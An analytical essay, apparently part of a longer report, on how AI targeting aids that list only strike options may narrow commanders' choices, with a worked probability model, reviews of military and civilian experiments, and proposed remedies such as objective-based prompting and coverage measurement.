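The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them work outside their usual training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot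 parts of it. However, the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text for its software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Even so, 97 percent is high for unfamiliar problems, and some of them had little to do with strikes. Participants had to reroute aircraft whose home base was damaged, gather intelligence on an odd electromagnetic signal, and protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. So a course-of-action generator can produce non-strike options when the problem calls for them, though it couldn't in the second experiment because every problem was about how to destroy something.

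Neither experiment measured coverage. The judges in the third experiment assessed whether a plan would work, but 300 workable plans may still omit the best one, and many may be near-copies. Ohlund's example of what machines add is a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support. Those differences matter a great deal to the crew, but every plan sends the bomber to the same target.

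## What this predicts for a commander

A commander who receives 300 ways to send a bomber to one building can compare them for an hour without asking whether to bomb the building. Research on consideration sets supports five testable predictions about commanders who are free to do something other than strike but whose targeting aid lists only strikes.

| Prediction | Support so far | What would count against it |
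|---|---|---|
| Commanders seldom evaluate options that the aid doesn't list | Good for people in general, untested for commanders | They regularly ask about unlisted options before deciding |
| After rejecting one candidate, they turn to the next candidate and not to another kind of action | Weak | Rejections often lead to plans to watch, capture or warn |
| Time pressure strengthens both effects | Moderate, but mostly theoretical | They behave the same way under long and short deadlines |
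| Better ranking does not repair an omission | Strong | They choose unlisted options more often when the ranking improves |
| Commanders who believe the list is complete search less | Moderate | They search equally hard whatever they believe about the list |

Tourists who heard about a film asked hardly anything about what else they could do, and fewer than a fifth of the managers Nutt studied developed a second option. The airline pilots are a closer comparison. When the screen showed a suggested route, most of them explored a different kind of route in some cases but not in others. However, they had a map and drawing tools in front of them, and every alternative was another route. A commander who wants an alternative to a strike may have to leave the program and call someone, so we shouldn't expect commanders to look further than the pilots did.

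Researchers know much less about what people do after a rejection. The search models suggest that they will look at the next candidate, because that takes one click and planning a capture may take days. The reason for the rejection matters too. A commander who turns down a strike because a family lives next door has learned only about that house, not about whether strikes are the right approach. But the fire commanders Klein interviewed thought of a new plan when the first one failed, though they had no software offering them another.

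The supply of candidate targets could also affect whether a commander thinks of alternatives. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. With the human-led process, a commander who rejects a target waits more than three days on average for the next one, and has time to think of something else. With the AI system, the average wait is less than half an hour. Shereshevsky argues that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't attack everything the law allowed, and that AI removes this limit. He presents this as theory, without data.

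Time pressure makes it harder to evaluate anything new, and consumers rely more on simple screening rules when they are in a hurry. But the experiments on time pressure mostly measured the quality of people's choices, such as chess moves, and not whether people looked for options beyond a list.

The prediction about ranking has the best support because it is nearly a matter of logic, as sorting a list adds no options to it. It is uncertain whether better ranking changes how often people look beyond the list. It could save the commander time to consider other options, or it could make the aid seem so dependable that looking for them seems pointless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that favours the second possibility. The review found that people made more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation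 whose accuracy varied.

Beliefs about completeness matter in the search models. The students who listed solutions to a parking shortage greatly underestimated how many good ones they had missed, but nobody had given them a list. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to vary what people believe about how the software made its list.

### What an omission costs

The earlier formula for choosing from a machine's list treated finding a missing option as a single step. It helps to separate the decision to look from the success of the search:

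P(best action chosen) = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *e* × *b*

Here *c* is the list's coverage and *a* is the chance that the commander picks the best action when it is on the list. When the best action is not on the list, *e* is the chance that the commander looks beyond the list, and *b* is the chance that they then find and choose it.

Suppose that a strike is the best action in 80 of every 100 decisions, and a non-strike option is best in the other 20. The aid lists only strikes, but it always includes the best one, so *c* is 0.8. The commander picks the best action 90 percent of the time when it is on the list. When it isn't, the commander looks further 10 percent of the time, and half of those searches succeed. The chance of choosing the best action is then

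0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.73

By comparison, a commander with no aid might think of the best action 60 percent of the time and choose it in 85 percent of those cases, whatever kind of action it is. This commander would succeed 51 percent of the time. All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real commanders.

| Best action chosen | When a strike is best (80 decisions) | When a non-strike option is best (20 decisions) | Overall |
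|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 90% | 5% | 73% |
| With the aid and perfect choice among strikes (*a* = 1) | 100% | 5% | 81% |
| Without the aid | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The aid helps a great deal on average, but when the best action isn't a strike, the unaided commander is ten times as likely to choose it as the aided one. Better ranking can raise *a* to 1 and the overall figure to 81 percent, but the aided commander's chance of choosing the best action in those cases stays at 5 percent. To gain the same eight points by searching more, the commander would have to look beyond the list in 90 percent of the cases where the best action is missing, instead of 10 percent.

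An evaluator who tested the aid only on problems that call for a strike would record 90 percent against 51 and see no weakness. The Air Force's second planning experiment used only such problems.

The aid's advantage also depends on how often a strike is the best option. With the same success rates, the unaided commander does better overall if a strike is best in fewer than about 54 percent of decisions. An aid that suits a war against an advancing army could therefore be a poor choice for a peacekeeping mission, even if the software works equally well in both.

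The average treats every mistake as equally serious, which is doubtful. In 100 decisions, the commander with the aid misses 8 of the best strikes and 19 of the best non-strike options. The unaided commander misses about 39 and 10. If missing a non-strike option does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as missing the best strike, the unaided commander does less harm in total. Choosing the second-best strike may do very little harm, while bombing a house instead of capturing the man inside may kill his family. But a missed strike can let someone escape and kill others, so the ratio will vary between campaigns.

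The model underestimates how often a commander will correctly leave a target alone. The commander doesn't have to search for that option, because rejecting every strike has the same result. If leaving the target alone is best in 5 of the 20 non-strike cases, and the commander rejects every strike in 3 of those 5, the commander gets about 4 of the 20 right instead of 1. A general reluctance to approve strikes helps in these cases, but it doesn't produce a plan to capture or warn anyone.

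### How a commander differs from a shopper

Unlike most of the people in the experiments, commanders have trained for their decisions. Training should make them better judges of the options they see, and better at recognising a good alternative once they look for one. In the model, training raises *a* and *b*, but its effect on *e* is less certain. Strong chess players tend to think of good moves first, but experienced mechanics missed about as many possible faults as other people did. Training probably weakens the predictions most in situations that commanders have often practised.

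Commanders also have staffs, which is a stronger reason to doubt the predictions. Together, the students in the parking experiment thought of far more good actions than the average student did alone. An officer who used to run surveillance may suggest more surveillance without being asked. A staff helps only if its members speak up, and subordinates in Nutt's companies often didn't.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which an analyst did look further. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, was playing the enemy side, which used an AI system to watch hotel cameras. A man left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera a low priority. When another sensor later suggested that he had left, the analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The second sensor gave the analyst a reason to doubt the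 system's selection, which a staff that gets all its information through one aid may never have.

Lawyers mainly affect which of the proposed strikes go ahead. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and it requires commanders to take precautions to reduce that harm. A lawyer who asks whether a warning would save lives may introduce an unlisted option, which would slightly weaken the predicted effects. But the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, as Shereshevsky points out, so a strike can be legal and still be worse than waiting.

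Being responsible for the results could encourage a commander either to search further or to decide quickly. When the stakes are high, the options differ more in value, which makes further search more worthwhile in the search models, but delay can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which might make a commander readier to reject a strike. Talbert sees the opposite pressure in military organisations that reward speed and penalise hesitation. Neither pressure gives the commander a particular reason to develop a different kind of plan.

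The timing of the list could undermine the analogy more than any of these differences. A shopper typically gets a list while deciding what to buy, but a commander may see one after months of planning. If the staff has already considered capturing someone and found it impossible, a list of strikes reflects that earlier decision, and judging by the screen alone would understate coverage. Earlier planning provides this protection only if someone considered the alternatives for that target and the situation hasn't changed since. It fails if the planners leave the question to the commander and the commander assumes they settled it.

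The problem is worse for a commander than for a shopper, because an enemy tries to keep real targets out of the commander's consideration set, whereas companies pay to get their products into the shopper's. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons. An aid's list may therefore omit good strikes because the enemy has learned what the software looks for. Non-strike options are also at a disadvantage, because there may be nobody whose job is to promote them.

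Overall, these differences leave commanders better protected than shoppers, but much of that protection comes from large staffs and unhurried planning. If an army uses AI to cut staff and planning time, its commanders will make choices under conditions closer to those in the experiments.

### Choice architecture and the human who decides

Legal scholars have raised a related concern about targeting aids. Taylor Woodcock discusses "choice architecture", the influence that the presentation of options can have on what people choose. An aid can influence a commander through what it lists, what it puts first and which figures it displays, even if the commander is free to reject every option.

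Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the view that these aids merely assist people. They conclude from reports of Israel's use of the aids since October 2023 that the aids increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets. They also conclude that this could limit or exclude human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

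Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, focuses more on numbers. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a threshold for expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs a more senior officer's approval. The threshold is meant to send hard decisions up the chain of command, but it may also lead people to ask whether a strike is under the limit when they should be asking whether the harm is excessive, or whether to strike at all.

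Talbert's "triage trap", in which alternatives never reach the commander, is closest to the problem of missing options. He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Some military organisations share the concern. The Royal Australian Air Force, for example, warns in a short learning note that AI can "quietly shrink command choice by filtering options before leaders decide".

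Human review protects much better against a wrong nomination than against a missing option. The usual reply to concerns about targeting aids is that a human still makes the decision, as Admiral Cooper has promised for US forces. Dorsey describes the assumption behind this reply, which is that an aid's errors aren't critical because the people who check its output can correct them. A reviewer with good information can reject the nomination of a wrong house. But when the aid omits the best action, the reviewer has to suspect that something is missing, look for it and find it, and the right to reject nominations doesn't make any of these steps likely.

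American policy relies on the same distinction between deciding and assisting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not aids that give commanders ranked courses of action. They think these aids have escaped scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgement as long as it doesn't use force itself.

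The critics' evidence is also limited. Dorsey and Bo rely on reported uses of the Israeli systems, and Talbert argues from examples rather than measurements. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to judge Lavender's nominations were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, people made an important decision when they set the threshold, before any particular name appeared.

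Human staffs also shape choices. An officer who brings the commander three plans has left others out, and may have put a favourite first. Talbert blames institutions more than software for the triage trap, and thinks AI speeds up existing pressures. The important comparison is between the aid's coverage and that of the staff it replaces. Calling the aid a choice architecture doesn't show which has better coverage, and neither does having a human make the final decision.

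### Experiments with military participants

Researchers have begun to test how military personnel respond to AI advice about the use of force, and the results suggest that they don't approve whatever a machine proposes. The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

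Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

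This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limits. People may also be more cautious in an experiment than at the end of a long shift. The study is little evidence about missing options, because participants judged strikes that someone had already proposed. A person can distrust the aid, reject its strike and still never think of capturing the target. In the model, distrust lowers *a* when a strike is best and helps when the best action is to leave the target alone. Adding detail may reverse both effects, but neither distrust nor added detail presents the commander with a missing plan.

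Kahn and colleagues studied a narrower task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds at a time. In most trials they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

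| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change their answer to follow right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the first row understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of cadets followed it, after adjusting for age, sex, experience with AI and skill at the task. The adjustment for skill matters because the public got only 52 percent of the practice questions right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 percent.

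Kahn and colleagues call the second row algorithm aversion, but it probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. Their calculation uses about as many trials as we would expect if it covered every easier trial with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

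The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. This fits the idea that people rely more on a source they believe in, though it concerns the correctness of advice rather than the completeness of a list. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the design couldn't test what people do when an aid fails to mention something. It also can't show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the two groups differed in other ways and the cadets took the survey three years later.

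*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment in Australia in which trainee officers acted as a gunner protecting a patrol. The trainees watched 12 short clips in which a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. AI labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent, and the trainees could shoot or let the clip finish.

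The labels had no statistically significant effect among 54 trainees who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference. With only 27 people, the second round could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trainees always had the obvious option of not shooting, and they could check a label against the footage. A commander reading a list of strikes may have neither advantage.

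Attitudes are easier to measure among senior officers than behaviour. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to judge AI systems described with varying features. When AI was used for strategic decisions, officers trusted it more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left humans some control and had international oversight. They might therefore welcome an aid that suggests non-strike options, but the survey doesn't show whether they would notice if an aid left those options out.

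### How to test the predictions directly

None of these experiments gave people a list from which the researchers had deliberately removed the best action. A new experiment could do this, recruiting serving officers to work in small planning teams, since Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments for studying how military organisations affect the use of AI. A separate panel of experienced officers would first write and rate many possible actions for each scenario. The best action would be a strike in half the scenarios, and watching, capturing or warning someone in the others. The researchers would drop any scenario on which the panel couldn't agree.

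They would then assign teams at random to different lists.

| What the team receives | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| No list | How often teams find the best action unaided |
| Six strikes in a rough order | How often teams evaluate unlisted options |
| The same six strikes in the best order | Whether better ranking repairs the omission |
| Five strikes and the best non-strike option | Whether teams choose that option once they see it |

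Half the teams with each kind of list would have five minutes, and the rest would have an hour. In some scenarios, the first strike on the list would have an obvious flaw, such as a school next to the target, so that nearly every team would reject it. The researchers could then record whether each team moved to the second strike or began to discuss something else.

Testing beliefs about whether the list is complete takes more care, because telling people that it omits captures will make them think of captures. Two further groups should therefore read the same description of other possible actions. The researchers would tell one group that the software had assessed those actions and ranked them below the strikes, and the other that it had not assessed them. If the second group looked further than the first, the difference would come from what they believed about the list, since both had read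 about the alternatives. The researchers would have to explain afterwards that what they had told the first group was false in some scenarios.

If teams asked for more options through a large button marked "other actions", the button itself would remind them that other options exist. It would be better to give every team an ordinary message line to its staff, and to count what the team asks about as well as what it chooses.

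Some of these effects would be much easier to detect than others. If 30 percent of teams in one group looked beyond the list and 10 percent in another did, a study with one decision per team would need about 62 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If time pressure cut the rate from 10 percent to 5, the study would need about 435 teams in each group. Researchers who want to study time pressure should therefore begin with scenarios in which teams with plenty of time often look further.

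## Ways to bring missing options back

A commander can choose a missing option only if someone adds it to the list or the commander looks for it and finds it. Adding it to the list usually helps more. In the example of 100 decisions, the commander with the aid chose the best action 73 times. If the commander looked beyond the list in half of the cases where the best action was missing, instead of a tenth, that number would rise to 77. If the aid listed the best action in half of those cases, the number would rise to about 82, because the commander would no longer have to suspect that something was missing.

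### Listing your own options first

People can write down their own options before they see the machine's. That way, they search their memories before its list can influence them, and they can compare the two lists to find options the machine left out. In flight-planning experiments, Smith and colleagues found that an early suggestion changes how people assess the situation, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

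*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, reports the closest military test, of a program that lists the courses of action an enemy might take. Eighteen participants from the US Army and Air Force each worked on three scenarios, using a different method for each. In one method, they listed enemy plans by hand and then chose between their whole list and the program's. In another, they also began by hand but could revise their list after seeing the program's. In the third, they saw the program's list before making their own.

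For one scenario, the program's list left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Five participants made the same omission, and four of them had made their own list first. This doesn't show that listing first does harm, because two of the three methods began that way. If participants were split evenly among the methods, 12 of the 18 listed first, and at least four of the five who made the omission would be in that group 44 percent of the time by chance.

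However, only one participant had left out such plans when working by hand. At least three of the four must have thought of the missing kind of plan and dropped it after seeing the program's list. Some may have been unable to keep it, because one method made them accept or reject each list as a whole. Three of the five experts repeated the omission, compared with two of the 13 less experienced participants. These counts are very small, and in one place the paper gives the number who repeated the mistake as three. Still, they suggest staff should merge the two lists instead of choosing between them.

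People who make their own judgement first still move towards the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the advice, so an expert who began at 20 percent and saw an AI estimate of 40 would end up near 30. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

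People also need to see the machine's options before they narrow down their own. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave 148 teams of three 15 minutes to search for product ideas, 15 minutes to select and develop the best, and 10 minutes to review them. Some teams had a language model during the search, and others had the same model during selection.

| | No AI | AI during search | AI during selection |
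|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas in hand when selection began | About 4 | About 20 | About 4 |
| Expert rating, compared with no AI | – | 0.49 points higher | No detectable gain |
| Submitted text that existed before selection | 22% | 71% | 5% |

A larger pool of ideas helps because a team can discard most of them and keep the best. If ideas vary like the options in the earlier worked example, the best three of four average 0.34 in value, while the best three of 20 average 1.47. Teams that got the AI late submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without it, but the proposals were no better. Huang and colleagues argue that these teams had too little time left to compare new ideas, and kept them because they expected some credit for quantity. Teams submitted some of the late ideas without ever mentioning them in their chat.

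A commander who must choose one plan gets no such credit and might ignore late options instead of keeping them. Either way, nobody compares them properly. A sensible order would be to list one's own options, add the machine's, and only then reject any. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether teams should list their own ideas before using the AI.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes another approach, in which people solve the problem themselves and consult the AI only if they aren't confident. This could save time, but it often wouldn't bring back missing options. People who underestimate how much they have missed, as the students in the parking experiment did, would see little reason to ask.

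### Starting from objectives

In Ralph Keeney's value-focused thinking, people write down what they want to achieve before looking for ways to achieve it. For example, an officer who starts with the aim of protecting a town, instead of a list of rocket launchers to choose from, could also think of intercepting the rockets, cutting off their supply or moving the residents. Starting with the aim makes a search for more options more likely to succeed, and may prompt people to search in the first place.

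People also need help identifying their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list what had mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28 and matched these with the ones they had listed themselves. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided.

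Students may tick "personal growth" just because it sounds sensible, which would exaggerate how much they had missed. But the average student had missed four of the ten objectives they ranked highest. Ten percent had missed the one they ranked first, and 71 percent had missed at least one of their top five. The exercise took about 15 minutes.

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. People identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. When prompted with objectives, they created more and better alternatives. This is the most direct evidence that a remedy brings back good options, but it comes from personal decisions, and better alternatives don't guarantee a better final choice.

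The form of the prompt affects how many missing objectives people recover. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), about half of the students who had missed objectives said their thinking had been too narrow, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. Experiments then tested remedies for both problems. People listed more objectives, of equal quality, when researchers gave them the names of categories to fill in, or when researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less, just as specific examples had helped less than general hints with the parking problem.

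For a targeting aid, this suggests listing headings such as "watch", "capture", "warn" and "leave alone" next to the strike options, instead of one example of a non-strike option. A heading takes a second to read, but someone still has to work out a plan for it.

### Asking the machine for something different

A user who suspects that an option is missing can change the software's instructions. This can quickly improve coverage if the software can produce the missing kind of option. In Weasel, for example, the user can untick an assumption about the enemy, such as that it will defend every approach, and see which new plans appear. Hayes and Schlabach's *FOX-GA* describes a planning aid for military staffs that also gives users control over objectives and options.

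Giving the computer new limits may just produce the same answer. In the last case that Layton and colleagues gave their pilots, one pilot asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the computer returned a route north of the storm. When he later allowed light turbulence and light rain, it returned a northern route again. He found the southern route, which he eventually chose, by drawing it himself.

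Letting users ask for the best option of a different kind would be more useful. A commander could then request the best plan to capture someone or keep watching a building, even without knowing which setting had excluded it. AI may not provide this variety unless people direct it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that people working without AI produced the most diverse product ideas, followed by people who identified a problem and left the AI to find a solution. A staff could likewise define the problem broadly and have the software work out the details.

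Shopping software offers some evidence on requests of this kind. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* reports three user trials in which shoppers could criticise a recommended product and receive new recommendations. They made more accurate decisions, with less effort, when they could choose which of several products to criticise than when they saw only one. But all the products came from a catalogue, and most military problems have no catalogue of courses of action.

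### Having the machine criticise a person's plan

In a critiquing system, the person proposes a plan and the machine reviews it. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes programs that suggest improvements, point out risks and indicate alternatives. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers them suitable for open-ended problems and for users who don't want to give up the decision, partly because such a system can work with limited knowledge. For example, a program that can't plan a capture can still point out that a plan includes no warning for the neighbours.

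Hayes and colleagues note that the flight-planning researchers suggested, but didn't test, critiquing as a way to limit the damage from a poor computer suggestion. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 21 people who chose investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds, while the other required people to write down their reasoning and then inserted feedback into their text.

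The feedback fitted people's own thinking better and led to slightly better portfolios. But the assistant that recommended funds gave people more new ideas for less effort, and participants split evenly over which they preferred. So a critic may improve the plan someone already has without introducing a different one. If a commander proposes a strike, the critic might suggest only a better time for it. Writing down the reasoning also takes time. In a preliminary test, people typically needed about eight minutes to study the 31 funds, choose a portfolio and explain it.

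An assistant can also ask questions instead of making suggestions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote an idea and then refined it with an AI. Their ideas became more varied when the AI asked questions, but less varied when it made suggestions or led the work. Asking questions avoids steering people towards the AI's ideas, though more varied ideas aren't necessarily better.

People can also stop listening to critics. Some teams appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) found that people often argue superficially for things they don't believe. A language model could take over the role, as one did in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). A junior member with a minority opinion felt less isolated, which might help with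 the reluctance to contradict superiors that Nutt described. But another participant reported ignoring the model more as the discussion went on. If a staff adds a weak non-strike plan to every briefing for the sake of balance, people might start to ignore those plans too.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Another approach, sometimes called evaluative AI, gives people evidence for and against several options and leaves the conclusion to them. It mainly affects how they judge the options shown, so it can bring back a missing option only if the evidence prompts them to think of it.

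Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who received one, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9.

The recommendations did change the kind of mistake people made. People who received them needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, even when they also had tools for exploring other interpretations. People who saw only the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. Knowing more about the subject didn't protect people from the shift, though all participants were members of the public. In targeting, a lower standard could mean accepting more false matches. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy might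 miss this.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, also found no gain in accuracy when 375 people estimated whether others had above-average incomes. People who could open the evidence for and against took about ten seconds longer per decision than those given a recommendation, and only 63 percent opened it in every round. Kornowicz notes that Le and colleagues had found that a similar approach improved decisions without slowing people down when they classified house prices, with six facts to consider instead of 20.

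Seeing both sides may not be enough to make people think independently. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. Even when they saw arguments for both possible answers, they routinely deferred to the model and did no better than the model alone.

Pilots may benefit more from continuous support than from recommendations alone. Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment in which some pilots received a recommendation and others received continuous support, such as highlighted problems at nearby airports. The pilots accepted continuous support more readily and were less likely to rely on it uncritically, and combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions. Continuous support keeps several airports in view, so a pilot can notice one that the software ranked low.

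### Showing what the software left out

An aid could also show which options it removed and why. This might prompt a commander to look further, and the reasons would show where. The display should separate options the software rejected from those it never assessed. For example, it might show that the software rejected 34 of the 40 strikes it considered, 20 of them because no aircraft was available, and that it did not assess surveillance, capture or warnings. If the display left out the unassessed actions, a commander might assume that the software had considered them and found them worse.

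Layton and colleagues suggested that pilots could tell the computer to hide or dim every route with more than light turbulence. Dimming is better for this purpose because the pilot can still see and reconsider the excluded routes.

Nobody has properly tested how showing exclusions affects military planners. Weasel let users read the fixed rules that limited its plans, and all 18 participants also received these rules on paper. Five still repeated Weasel's omission. Since everyone had the paper copy, the experiment can't show whether more would have done so without it.

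Showing every rejected strike would defeat the purpose of the list, because few people would need to read through all 34. Grouping them by the reason for rejection would make them easier to review, and users could open a group if its reason looked wrong.

### Measuring coverage

To report an aid's coverage, a developer needs to know which options the aid should have listed. Researchers built master lists for the parking and business school studies, and evaluators could do the same for military scenarios. Several groups of officers would list actions without seeing the aid, and a separate panel would rate the combined list. The evaluators would then count how often the aid's list contained the action the panel rated best.

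If it did so in 80 of 100 scenarios, its coverage would probably be between 71 and 87 percent. Coverage should also be reported separately for each kind of action, since an aid that lists only strikes can still have a high average.

The master list may be incomplete too. The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake could help estimate how many actions are missing. Suppose one group of officers lists 20 good actions, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's actions, so its 15 may be about half of all the good actions, which suggests a total of 30. Together the groups listed 25, so about five are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to miss the same unusual actions.

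People rather than language models should do the rating. Huang and colleagues had four human experts and ten language models judge the teams' proposals. The models' ratings showed the benefit of having AI but not the harm from getting it late.

Publishing coverage doesn't add options by itself. A low figure might encourage commanders to look further, as the warning about missing objectives did in the 2010 experiments. A high figure might reassure commanders too much, especially if their situation differs from the test scenarios.

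### Which remedies fit the time available

Among these tests, only the Weasel study had military participants.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Time needed | Tested with military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with objectives | Strongest: more and better options in several studies | Minutes to hours | No |
| Adding AI options before narrowing down | Good: one randomised experiment with 148 teams | Minutes | No |
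| Listing one's own options first | Weak: didn't prevent a copied omission | Minutes | Yes, 18 people |
| Changing the machine's limits | Mixed: can return the same kind of option | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but not separately |
| Having the machine criticise a plan | Limited: slight gains among 21 investors | Minutes | No |
| Showing evidence without a recommendation | Mixed: usually no gain in accuracy | 10 to 20 seconds more per decision | No |
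| Showing what the software left out | Almost untested | Seconds, if grouped | Only the program's rules, with no comparison group |
| Measuring coverage | Untested as an aid to decisions | Days beforehand, seconds to read | No |

When a commander has only seconds to decide, most of the work must happen beforehand. Staff can agree on non-strike options for common situations and have the aid show them beside the strikes. This raises coverage without requiring the commander to search for options, though a prepared option may not suit the case.

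An officer with a few minutes can write a short list of plans before opening the aid, combine it with the aid's list, and ask for the best plan of another kind. A staff with several hours can begin with objectives and also give them to a second group of officers who haven't seen the aid's list. A plan that people make themselves can be worse than the aid's, as some of the pilots' sketched routes were, so the staff should test every plan against the same risks before rejecting any.
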